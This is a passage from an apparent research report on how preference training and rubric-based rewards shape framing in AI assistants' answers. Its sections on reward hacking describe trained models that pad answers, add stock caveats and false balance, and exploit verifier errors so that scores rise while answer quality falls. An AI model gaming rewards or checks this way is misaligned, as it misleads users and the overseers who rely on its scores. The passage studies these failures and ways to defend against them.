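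An imbalance wouldn't prove that raters liked the frame. They might prefer answers that say "90 recover" because those answers are also clearer. DPO could still teach the frame along with the clarity, so the imbalance would be a reason to run the drift test on the finished model. Wangsajaya and colleagues used features of training answers to explain how a model later treated passages it read. The link should be more direct in a frame audit, which would use the wording of training answers to predict the wording of later answers.

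### A bias that tuning did not create

Some of an assistant's generosity may come from pretraining. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise badly designed research. They removed the results from 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to a conference and asked models whether each remaining proposal was methodologically sound. They checked the answers against scores from the conference's reviewers. Twelve finished models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average.

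One explanation is that training on human approval makes models reluctant to criticise. To test it, Ho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Prompt | Proposals | Base model approved | Tuned model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unsound | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Standard | Sound | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Strict | Unsound | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| Strict | Sound | 3.4% | 17.2% |

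With the standard prompt, the two versions were almost equally over-optimistic, which suggests the over-optimism came from pretraining. The strict prompt was an instruction to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. With that prompt, both versions rejected most good proposals too, but the tuned version rejected fewer of them. Tuning therefore changed how the model judged proposals, which a study using only the standard prompt would have missed.

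This comparison covers one pair of models, and a Qwen base model may not be free of the effects of preference training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. If they did the same for Qwen3.5, its base version could have learned tendencies that an earlier model acquired in preference training.

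The benchmark also measures how kindly a model judges a proposal, not how it would word the facts about one.

A more thorough test would tune each base model on several datasets. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases such as the framing effect, a bias that comes from pretraining should stay much the same whichever dataset the developer uses.

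## Rubrics that require balanced presentation

A developer who doesn't want an assistant to learn flattering wording from ratings can reward balanced wording directly, for example by having another model grade each answer against a rubric during training. The rubric's criteria have to be specific, because "be balanced" would leave the grading model to decide what balance means.

### What the criteria can demand

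A rubric for answers about the operation could include these criteria:

- The answer gives both frames of the figure.
- It uses absolute numbers, with the same denominator for every treatment it compares.
- It mentions material risks, meaning those that could change the patient's decision, alongside the benefits.
- It adds no loaded words that are absent from the source.

Professional standards and regulations also require balance. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a checklist for materials that help patients choose between treatments, ask for probabilities to be given with a common denominator and presented in a balanced way that limits framing bias. American rules on prescription drug advertising require a fair balance between a drug's effectiveness and its side effects. American rules for investment advisers forbid advertisements that discuss potential benefits without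 treating the material risks fairly. Rubric writers have to turn fairness into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer, whereas regulators can judge it case by case.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), advises against giving a relative change in risk alongside the absolute one. If a treatment cuts a risk from 8% to 4%, the risk falls by half in relative terms but by only 4 percentage points in absolute terms. Experiments suggest that the more impressive relative figure influences people's preferences even when they also see the absolute one. A rubric should therefore reward an answer for adding the second frame but not for adding a relative risk.

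The criterion on loaded words should cover softening as well as exaggeration. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models report political parties' positions, tests separately whether an answer adds charged rhetoric and whether it softens the party's own. If a source called the operation's complications "life-threatening", an answer that called them "horrifying" would fail the first test, and one that called them "unpleasant" would fail the second.

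Which risks are material depends on who is asking. If an answer to an 80-year-old leaves out the risk figure for patients over 75, a grading model might not detect the omission unless the rubric names that figure. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every prompt from criteria written for a particular one. Developers can have a model write the prompt-specific criteria, but if those criteria didn't account for the patient's age, the rubric would reward answers that didn't either.

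### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its principles, and under the 2025 text of the Spec, selective emphasis counts as steering. OpenAI last updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own capabilities, and the notes contain nothing about framing.

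OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company never to use system messages, its standing instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That rules out one deliberate cause of slant, but a model could still pick up a slant in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that the company's released models do not yet fully follow the spec.

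Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, classes deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. But it allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone.

"90 in 100 recover" may not break either company's rules. A model that uses the phrase out of habit is not serving an agenda, and the figure is true and easily converted to "10 in 100 don't recover". A rubric that always required both frames would therefore seem stricter than either document.

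### Turning criteria into a reward

A model called the verifier marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). Shan and Shao describe the reward as the sum of these marks, each multiplied by its criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight gives a score between 0 and 1:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is its mark. Suppose the 80-year-old asks how risky the operation is, and the assistant has the figures for all patients and for those over 75. It might give one of these answers:

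- Answer A: "The operation has an excellent record: 90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication."
- Answer B: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication, and 10 have one."
- Answer C: "Overall, 90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication, and 10 have one. Among patients over 75, 70 in 100 recover without one and 30 have one."

With invented weights, the answers score as follows:

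| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures match the source | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer gives the complication rate for patients over 75 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer gives both frames | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The numbers are absolute, with a common denominator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer adds no loaded words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Answer A gets less than half the marks although its figure is correct. Answer B loses 0.3 for leaving out the rate for the patient's age group. If the age criterion had a weight of 1 instead of 3, answer B would score 0.88, and training would push much less strongly towards answer C.

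Yes/no marks are easy to add up, but Shan and Shao describe them as coarse. An answer that puts both figures in its first sentence gets the same mark as one that mentions complications at the end of a long page.

### How much weight a criterion needs

A developer may want to keep a reward model trained on human ratings and add the rubric score to it:

total reward = *r* + *m* × score

Here *r* is the reward model's score and *m* is the number of reward points that a perfect rubric score is worth. Suppose raters choose a favourable answer over an equally good two-sided one 55% of the time, which gives the favourable answer a bonus of 0.20. The criterion requiring both frames adds *m* × *w*/*W* to the two-sided answer's reward, where *w* is the criterion's weight and *W* is the total weight. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of the two-sided answer over the favourable one by

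e^((*m* × *w*/*W* − 0.20)/β)

In the example rubric, the criterion has 2 of the 10 points of weight. At *m* = 1, it adds 0.20 and cancels the bonus, so training doesn't change the odds. At *m* = 2, the two-sided answer has a net advantage of 0.20, and its odds rise 7.4 times when β is 0.1. The table shows the share of the total weight that the criterion has to exceed to outweigh different rating preferences:

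| Raters who choose the favourable answer | Bonus | Share needed at *m* = 1 | Share needed at *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 41% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 85% | 21% |

A larger *m* lets the developer keep the criterion's share small, but it also makes every other criterion count for more against the ratings.

A criterion can outweigh the bonus and still be too weak to reverse an existing tendency towards favourable answers. Suppose the policy starts with 90% favourable answers and 10% two-sided ones, and the developer wants to reverse those shares. The odds of a two-sided answer have to rise 81-fold, from 1 in 9 to 9 to 1. At β = 0.1 this takes a net advantage of 0.44, so the criterion has to add 0.64, including the 0.20 needed to offset the bonus. That is 64% of the rubric's weight at *m* = 1 and 16% at *m* = 4.

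Verifier errors raise the required weight further. If the verifier wrongly fails 10% of two-sided answers and wrongly passes 10% of one-sided ones, the average difference in marks shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The criterion then needs 25% of the weight, instead of 20%, to cancel a bonus of 0.20 at *m* = 1.

Peters and colleagues use a majority vote of three judge models, which could reduce errors. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

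Even a heavily weighted criterion doesn't affect the choice between "90 recover" and "10 have a complication", because both fail it. If raters prefer the favourable figure, training still pushes the assistant towards it whenever it gives only one. Developers who test the trained model should therefore count the frames in its one-sided answers separately.

The developer could also drop the ratings and train on the rubric score alone. Raters' preference for a frame would no longer matter, but the rubric would then have to cover everything else that makes an answer good.

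### What readers like and what they understand

Balanced answers may well get lower ratings, and experts do not always recommend giving both frames. In its guidance, EFSA advises communicators to frame messages positively for readers with the least scientific knowledge, by stating how certain experts are of the more likely outcome. It recommends saying that experts are 95% certain something won't happen, because saying they are "5% certain" it will happen is misleading. For readers who want more detail, EFSA advises adding the main reasons why the outcome might occur and why it might not.

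This advice is about how sure experts are of a conclusion, while the operation's figures describe how often something happens to patients. For frequencies, the guidance recommends forms such as "1 in 20". So a rubric could require both frames for a complication rate without contradicting the guidance, but requiring them for every number an assistant gives would contradict it.

Hart and colleagues review some research suggesting that people like positive wording. In one study, people rated positive expressions such as "probable" as more correct than negative ones such as "not certain", even when they thought both conveyed the same probability. Other research found that people like statements more, and believe them more readily, when they contain "more than" instead of "less than". These findings concern single phrases, and a rater might still value the extra information in a two-sided answer.

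People also don't always prefer the format they understand best. The guidance recommends against using pie charts to show uncertainty because they can confuse readers, though many people in the experiment behind this advice said they preferred pie charts. If people likewise preferred one-sided answers about the operation but understood two-sided answers better, low ratings would be a poor reason to abandon the two-sided ones.

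EFSA commissioned focus groups in 2016 and ran an online survey in 2017 to learn how its audiences understood uncertainty messages and which they preferred. Hart and colleagues warn that both studies were limited in design and execution. The wider literature is weak in a different way, because most experiments asked people how they reacted to a message. The guidance draws on 57 papers but identifies only one experiment that explicitly asked participants what the forecast said.

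A developer could test understanding directly by showing readers either a one-sided or a two-sided answer and then asking how many patients in 100 have a serious complication. If readers of the two-sided answer were right more often but rated it lower, the developer would have good reason to give the rubric more weight than the ratings.

### Tests of asking for balance

Three studies from 2026 are relevant to whether requiring balance works. Two changed the prompt, and the third only measured how models normally behave. None trained a model on a balance rubric or counted logically equivalent frames.

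*Polistemics* comes closest to a working balance rubric. Peters and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked what each party thought about an issue. Judges then answered yes/no questions about each reply. The researchers prompted the models as ordinary helpful assistants, so the results show how balanced they were by default.

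On the German questions, the models passed 98% of the impartiality checks, which covered praise, criticism, loaded language, softened rhetoric and party views presented as facts. But softened rhetoric was a recurring weakness, and the pass rate on that check fell by about 13 percentage points on average when the researchers swapped a party's real position for that of its furthest ideological opponent.

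A high overall score can hide a failure like this. If a model passed four of the five checks every time and the fifth only 90% of the time, its average would still be 98%. For the same reason, a developer who trains on a balance rubric should track each criterion separately.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models present both sides when asked to. They gave three models web pages that disagreed about 100 contentious topics and had them write a short report on each topic. One version of the prompt didn't mention disagreement. Another included a brief instruction to consider all perspectives and hedge where necessary, and a third gave detailed rules on attributing claims and noting conflicts.

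The researchers split each report into separate claims and counted those that some pages supported and others contradicted. A lower share is better, because a claim that acknowledges the disagreement should not contradict any of the pages:

| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
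| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The brief instruction helped by less than two percentage points, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's reports worse than they were with no instruction. With only 100 reports per setting, such small differences could be due to chance.

The measure may also penalise some balanced reports. Liu and colleagues point out that detailed rules could lead a model to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the scoring splits into two one-sided claims. A verifier that checked one sentence at a time would likewise treat "90 in 100 recover. 10 in 100 have a complication." as two one-sided claims. A criterion that requires both frames should therefore apply to the whole answer.

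In a separate test of accuracy, telling a model exactly where its sources conflicted worked better than a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence. Four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using documents from a web search. The general instruction raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, while feedback on the conflicts behind a model's first answer raised it by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Some of the extra gain may have come from having a second attempt. Still, a rubric could provide such feedback, since the verifier identifies which criteria an answer failed.

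An instruction to weigh both sides had a clearer effect in Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. The study concerns retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to a model to answer from. The researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to a system's library and asked it 210 controversial questions. Another model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. They compared two remedies: the instruction, and a filter that aimed to pass on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. The table gives the average scores with Claude Opus 4.8 as the answering model, where the percentages are the added documents' average share of the library's material on each controversy:

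| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone moved the average towards zero by 0.019 to 0.130, and the filter alone by 0.186 to 0.287. Yang and colleagues explain that a prompt can't supply evidence that the documents lack. The average could be near zero even if individual answers were unbalanced, because strongly supportive and strongly opposed answers would cancel out.

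An instruction to give both frames might work better than these results suggest, because an assistant can derive one figure from the other.

In Alessa and colleagues' study, a prompt instructing the model to avoid framing bias made little difference. Training on a rubric could do better than a prompt because it makes answers that meet the criteria more likely, instead of relying on the model to follow a general request. Shan and Shao's survey covers many systems that train models on rubrics, so a developer could add a criterion requiring both frames to an existing method. The frame drift test would then show whether the model also gave both figures in answers that weren't graded with a rubric.

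## How false balance and stock caveats satisfy such rubrics

A model trained on a balance rubric can earn marks with sentences that tell the patient almost nothing. It can add a stock caveat, a generic warning that would fit almost any answer. It can also use false balance, treating two sides as equal when the evidence for them is unequal.

Suppose that large trials support the operation's figures, and that the only objection comes from a website that claims, without data, that the operation does more harm than good. A patient of 50 asks how risky it is, and the assistant might give one of these answers:

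- Two-sided: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication, and 10 have one."
- Stock caveat: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication. All procedures carry risks; consult your doctor."
- False balance: "Some experts say that 90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication and 10 have one. Others say that the operation does more harm than good. Both views deserve equal weight."

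This rubric has five criteria for accuracy and balance, and two more that a model might add if a developer asked it to write a rubric for medical advice:

| Criterion | Two-sided | Stock caveat | False balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures match the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The numbers are absolute, with a common denominator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The answer adds no loaded words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
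| The answer gives both frames | Yes | No | Yes |
| The answer mentions material risks | Yes | Only if the verifier is lenient | Yes |
| The answer advises the patient to consult a doctor | No | Yes | No |
| The answer presents more than one point of view | No | No | Yes |

The false balance answer meets six criteria and the two-sided answer five, so the false balance answer scores higher if the criteria have equal weights. The stock caveat answer meets five with a lenient verifier and four with a strict one. An answer that gave both figures, the caveat and the website's objection would get full marks, so training on this rubric would push the model away from the plain two-sided answer.

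A verifier that accepts the stock caveat as a mention of material risks has made a mistake, because the caveat names no risk. The false balance answer gets its marks without any verifier error, because the rubric doesn't forbid giving a weak objection equal weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both verifier errors and gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

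### Errors by the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. They ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same criteria but were not used in training.

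At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met were rejected by all three judges. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was credit that none of the judges would have given. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

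Some of the disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B may be the judges' mistakes, since its marks matched those of medical and science experts about as well as the three judges' marks did.

The most common error, at 32.9% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, was the "missing conjunct", in which a criterion requires two things and the verifier passes an answer that has only one. A verifier that makes this error will give "90 recover" full credit on the criterion "states the benefit and its risk", even though that criterion is meant to prevent one-sided framing. In another 21.1% of cases, the verifier checked only that the answer was on the right topic, so "all procedures carry risks" could pass as a mention of material risks.

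GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the mix of errors was almost the same. With a better verifier, missing conjuncts would be rarer but still possible.

The verifiers made these errors even though they had instructions to pass an answer only if it met every part of a criterion. The one exception was for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where any one item was enough. Under that rule, the criterion "states the main risks, including the complication rate for patients over 75" doesn't require the rate for patients over 75. A rubric writer who wants that figure needs a separate criterion for it.

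### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether accurate marking was enough by comparing the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%.

On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness. They rated it 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

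These judges still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, so the 78.4% might have been lower under neutral instructions. The judges were also AI models, and nobody asked doctors or patients which answers they preferred.

The researchers suspect that the rubrics rewarded the wrong things. They sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which an answer meets by including something, and absence-based ones, which it meets by avoiding something, such as a factual error:

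| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers (a type of presence-based criterion) | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

One safety disclaimer criterion, for example, directly rewards the stock caveat that the user should consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. Satisfaction of safety disclaimer criteria rose by about 35 percentage points, more than for any other type. These criteria had only 8.4% of the weight but account for roughly a fifth of the total rise in the rubric score. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers slightly lower for safety, at 5.61 compared with 5.76.

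Rubric writers can easily list the facts and warnings an answer should include, but they would find it much harder to list every way it could mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this leads to rubrics that reward a model for adding material and rarely penalise it for adding too much. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such relationship, so the model probably made more errors because it made more claims.

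The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't train a second model on rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also ran each training configuration only once.

The quality loss was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of the weight. Judges without the rubric rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall. The smaller loss probably has more to do with the questions than with the physicians' more balanced rubrics, since the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and these judges hadn't seen them.

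Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that doesn't need a panel of judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this measure stopped improving around the middle of training, roughly when the judges' scores did, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. But the measure can't reveal a gap in the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, it improved until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

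### Whether models and users go along with false balance

User ratings may not counteract a rubric that rewards false balance, because users may not dislike it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 political issues. Some answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of these answers was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued for a person's own side scored slightly higher, at about 0.75.

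People gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the models' default answers. When they rated a balanced answer very low, they were more likely than with a default answer to complain of what the researchers call "false both-sides-ism". The researchers analysed reasons for dislike only for very low ratings, so they can have found this complaint about at most 4% of the balanced answers.

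However, the researchers deliberately chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". That is a political disagreement and doesn't show that the answer misrepresented any evidence. Whether an operation works is a factual question, on which one side can be much better supported. If patients liked the two-paragraph format just as much in answers about operations, their ratings would do little to discourage false balance.

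Models don't seem to fall into false balance just because a user doubts settled science. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with the user sounding neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. None of the models responded to scepticism by treating the science as an open debate. On climate, Llama-3.1-8B used almost three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5-7B became somewhat more assertive, and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

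Two of Llama's results were worrying exceptions. Its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. In climate conversations where the user became more sceptical over five turns, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the established facts less firmly. Cheon's average for all the climate questions barely moved because the firmer corrections and the weaker statements of fact largely cancelled out.

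These results concern pressure from users, not pressure in training. A model that resists a sceptical user might still learn to include a fringe objection if a rubric rewarded presenting more than one point of view.

False balance matters because readers may take it as a sign of how divided the experts are. Cheon didn't test readers, but cites earlier research in which people became less aware that scientists agree when they saw settled science covered as if it were still in dispute. The effect would fit the information leakage account of framing. A patient who reads one paragraph for an operation and one against it may reasonably infer that surgeons are evenly split. If 95 in 100 surgeons recommend it, stating that figure leaves her less to guess from the layout.

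### Criteria that an answer must meet together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from adding up marks, because a model can make up for missing the essential point by collecting easy marks. Its medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, another small open model, used two scores from HealthBench. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria for each case, while appropriateness uses physicians' criteria to measure whether it gets the main decision right, such as clearly stating an emergency referral. After the model was trained on a weighted sum of marks, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

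In one example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The proposed repair, called ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives an answer credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. For example, if "advises the patient to consult a doctor" and "states the complication rate" are worth one point each in a weighted sum, adding the stock caveat always earns one point. If the two criteria instead form a two-point group, and only 20% of the model's answers state the rate, the caveat earns two points in those answers and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.4. Once every answer has the caveat, stating the rate earns two points instead of one. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for adding the caveat and increases the reward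 for stating the rate.

The table gives the average results of three training runs for each method:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

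Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so brevity alone won't fix the problem. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score worked about as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the benefit comes from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

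None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The researchers attribute that level to conservative answers that fail most of the detailed requirements. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. ProRubric still adds up the marks for different groups, so a model can raise its score by adding material that satisfies another group. After training with ProRubric, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

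Grouping could also cause the missing conjunct error, because ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for several requirements. To avoid this, a developer could have the verifier mark each criterion separately and have a program check that all the marks are positive. But then a single wrong mark could fail a correct answer. If the verifier correctly passed each of three criteria 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass a fully correct answer only about 86% of the time.

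### Specific figures and penalties for generic text

A stock caveat can't satisfy a criterion that specifies the figure an answer must contain. For example, the criterion "states that 10 in 100 patients have a serious complication" is harder to meet with empty words than "mentions material risks". A verifier can also check the specific criterion without knowing anything about the operation.

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some support for this approach. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Under the medical rubrics, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. The science rubrics more often required a particular derivation or result. Naming an item under those rubrics left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers and produced no detectable gain on average.

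In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, satisfaction of criteria that required a specific assertion rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 35 points for criteria that required safety disclaimers. This also suggests that specific criteria are harder to satisfy superficially, although the two types differ in other ways.

But specific criteria don't prevent padding. Models trained on a weighted sum of the science criteria still lost 11.2 points on appropriateness, compared with 28.9 in medicine. The reward rose when an answer included correct material that no criterion required. An answer could likewise state the operation's complication rate exactly and then add the website's objection.

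A developer could discourage such additions with two absence-based criteria:

- The answer contains no warning that would fit equally well in an answer about any other operation.
- The answer doesn't give an objection more weight than its evidence supports.

The first should not penalise useful referrals. "Consult your doctor" would fail it, but "call the surgical team if the wound starts to bleed" would pass, because it tells the patient whom to call and when. The second works only if the rubric also describes the evidence, for example by stating that the website has no data. Otherwise the verifier would have to judge the dispute itself.

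In a weighted sum, a one-point penalty for generic warnings would only cancel a one-point reward for advising the patient to see a doctor. ProRubric's "failure clause" is a stronger penalty. An answer that does what the clause forbids loses all credit for that group of criteria.

When the researchers added a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers, the ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points, while ProRubric's fell by 5.8. After training, appropriateness averaged 36.8 with failure clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference that could be due to variation between training runs. The clauses also named faults such as delaying urgent care, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about penalties for generic warnings.

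### Leaving out criteria at random

A generic criterion such as "uses clear language" may appear in thousands of rubrics, so a model that finds an easy way to satisfy it gets a reward on nearly every prompt. The criterion "advises the user to consult a doctor" could have the same effect. Shan and Shao interpret this kind of exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent it by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions.

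Without dropout, the stronger model's scores rose at first and later fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table gives the stronger model's scores for the largest Qwen3 model:

| Test | Criteria left out | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

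Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. The best scores were similar with and without it, so a developer who regularly tested checkpoints with a stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping early. Leaving out too many criteria can also do harm, since medical scores late in training were slightly worse with 60% of them missing than with none. The researchers ran each condition once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

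A version called block dropout drops similar criteria together. Suppose a rubric rewards medical referrals twice, with "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "recommends professional advice". If each is dropped independently half the time, the caveat still earns credit 75% of the time. If they are dropped as a block, it earns credit only half the time. Block dropout raised the stronger model's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

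Dropout, which leaves out some of a rubric's criteria during training, is a weak remedy for stock caveats. Yang and colleagues show that it reduces every criterion's average contribution by the same proportion, and the training algorithm's usual scaling cancels the reduction. Adding "consult your doctor" would therefore still raise an answer's score on average. Dropout does make the training signal noisier for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion, so a model may learn to produce them more slowly. It can't correct false balance if the rubric has no criterion against it.

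### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer could look for such gaps by trying to cheat the rubric before the model does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with several AI models:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
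3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The verifier checks that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

The method, called RubricArmor, runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. In the example of the operation, the attacker might submit an answer with both figures, the stock caveat and the website's objection. The repair model could then replace the criterion "presents more than one point of view" with one about the strength of the evidence. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts or values needed to judge an answer, so the new criterion should state that no data support the objection.

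The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.09% of cases on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

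The attack helped less when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a faulty answer. Accuracy was then 71.69%, barely better than with no attack. A developer may therefore learn less by asking a model to criticise its own balance rubric than by asking it to write a misleading answer that passes.

The researchers also trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 real chat queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style. Since padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric, the researchers regard this as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces exploitation. They didn't test rubrics for balanced presentation.

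The method can't repair a defect that its judge doesn't detect. If the judge classified the website's objection as a useful second opinion, it would reject the attack and leave the rubric unchanged. A developer could check for this beforehand by giving the judge the stock caveat and false balance answers and asking what is wrong with them.

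## Correcting the ratings themselves

A balance rubric works against any lean towards favourable frames in the ratings but doesn't remove it. A developer could instead try to remove the lean, either while people rate answers or when a model learns from their choices. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on other biases, but none of their experiments involved frames, so each method would need adapting.

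### Changing how people rate

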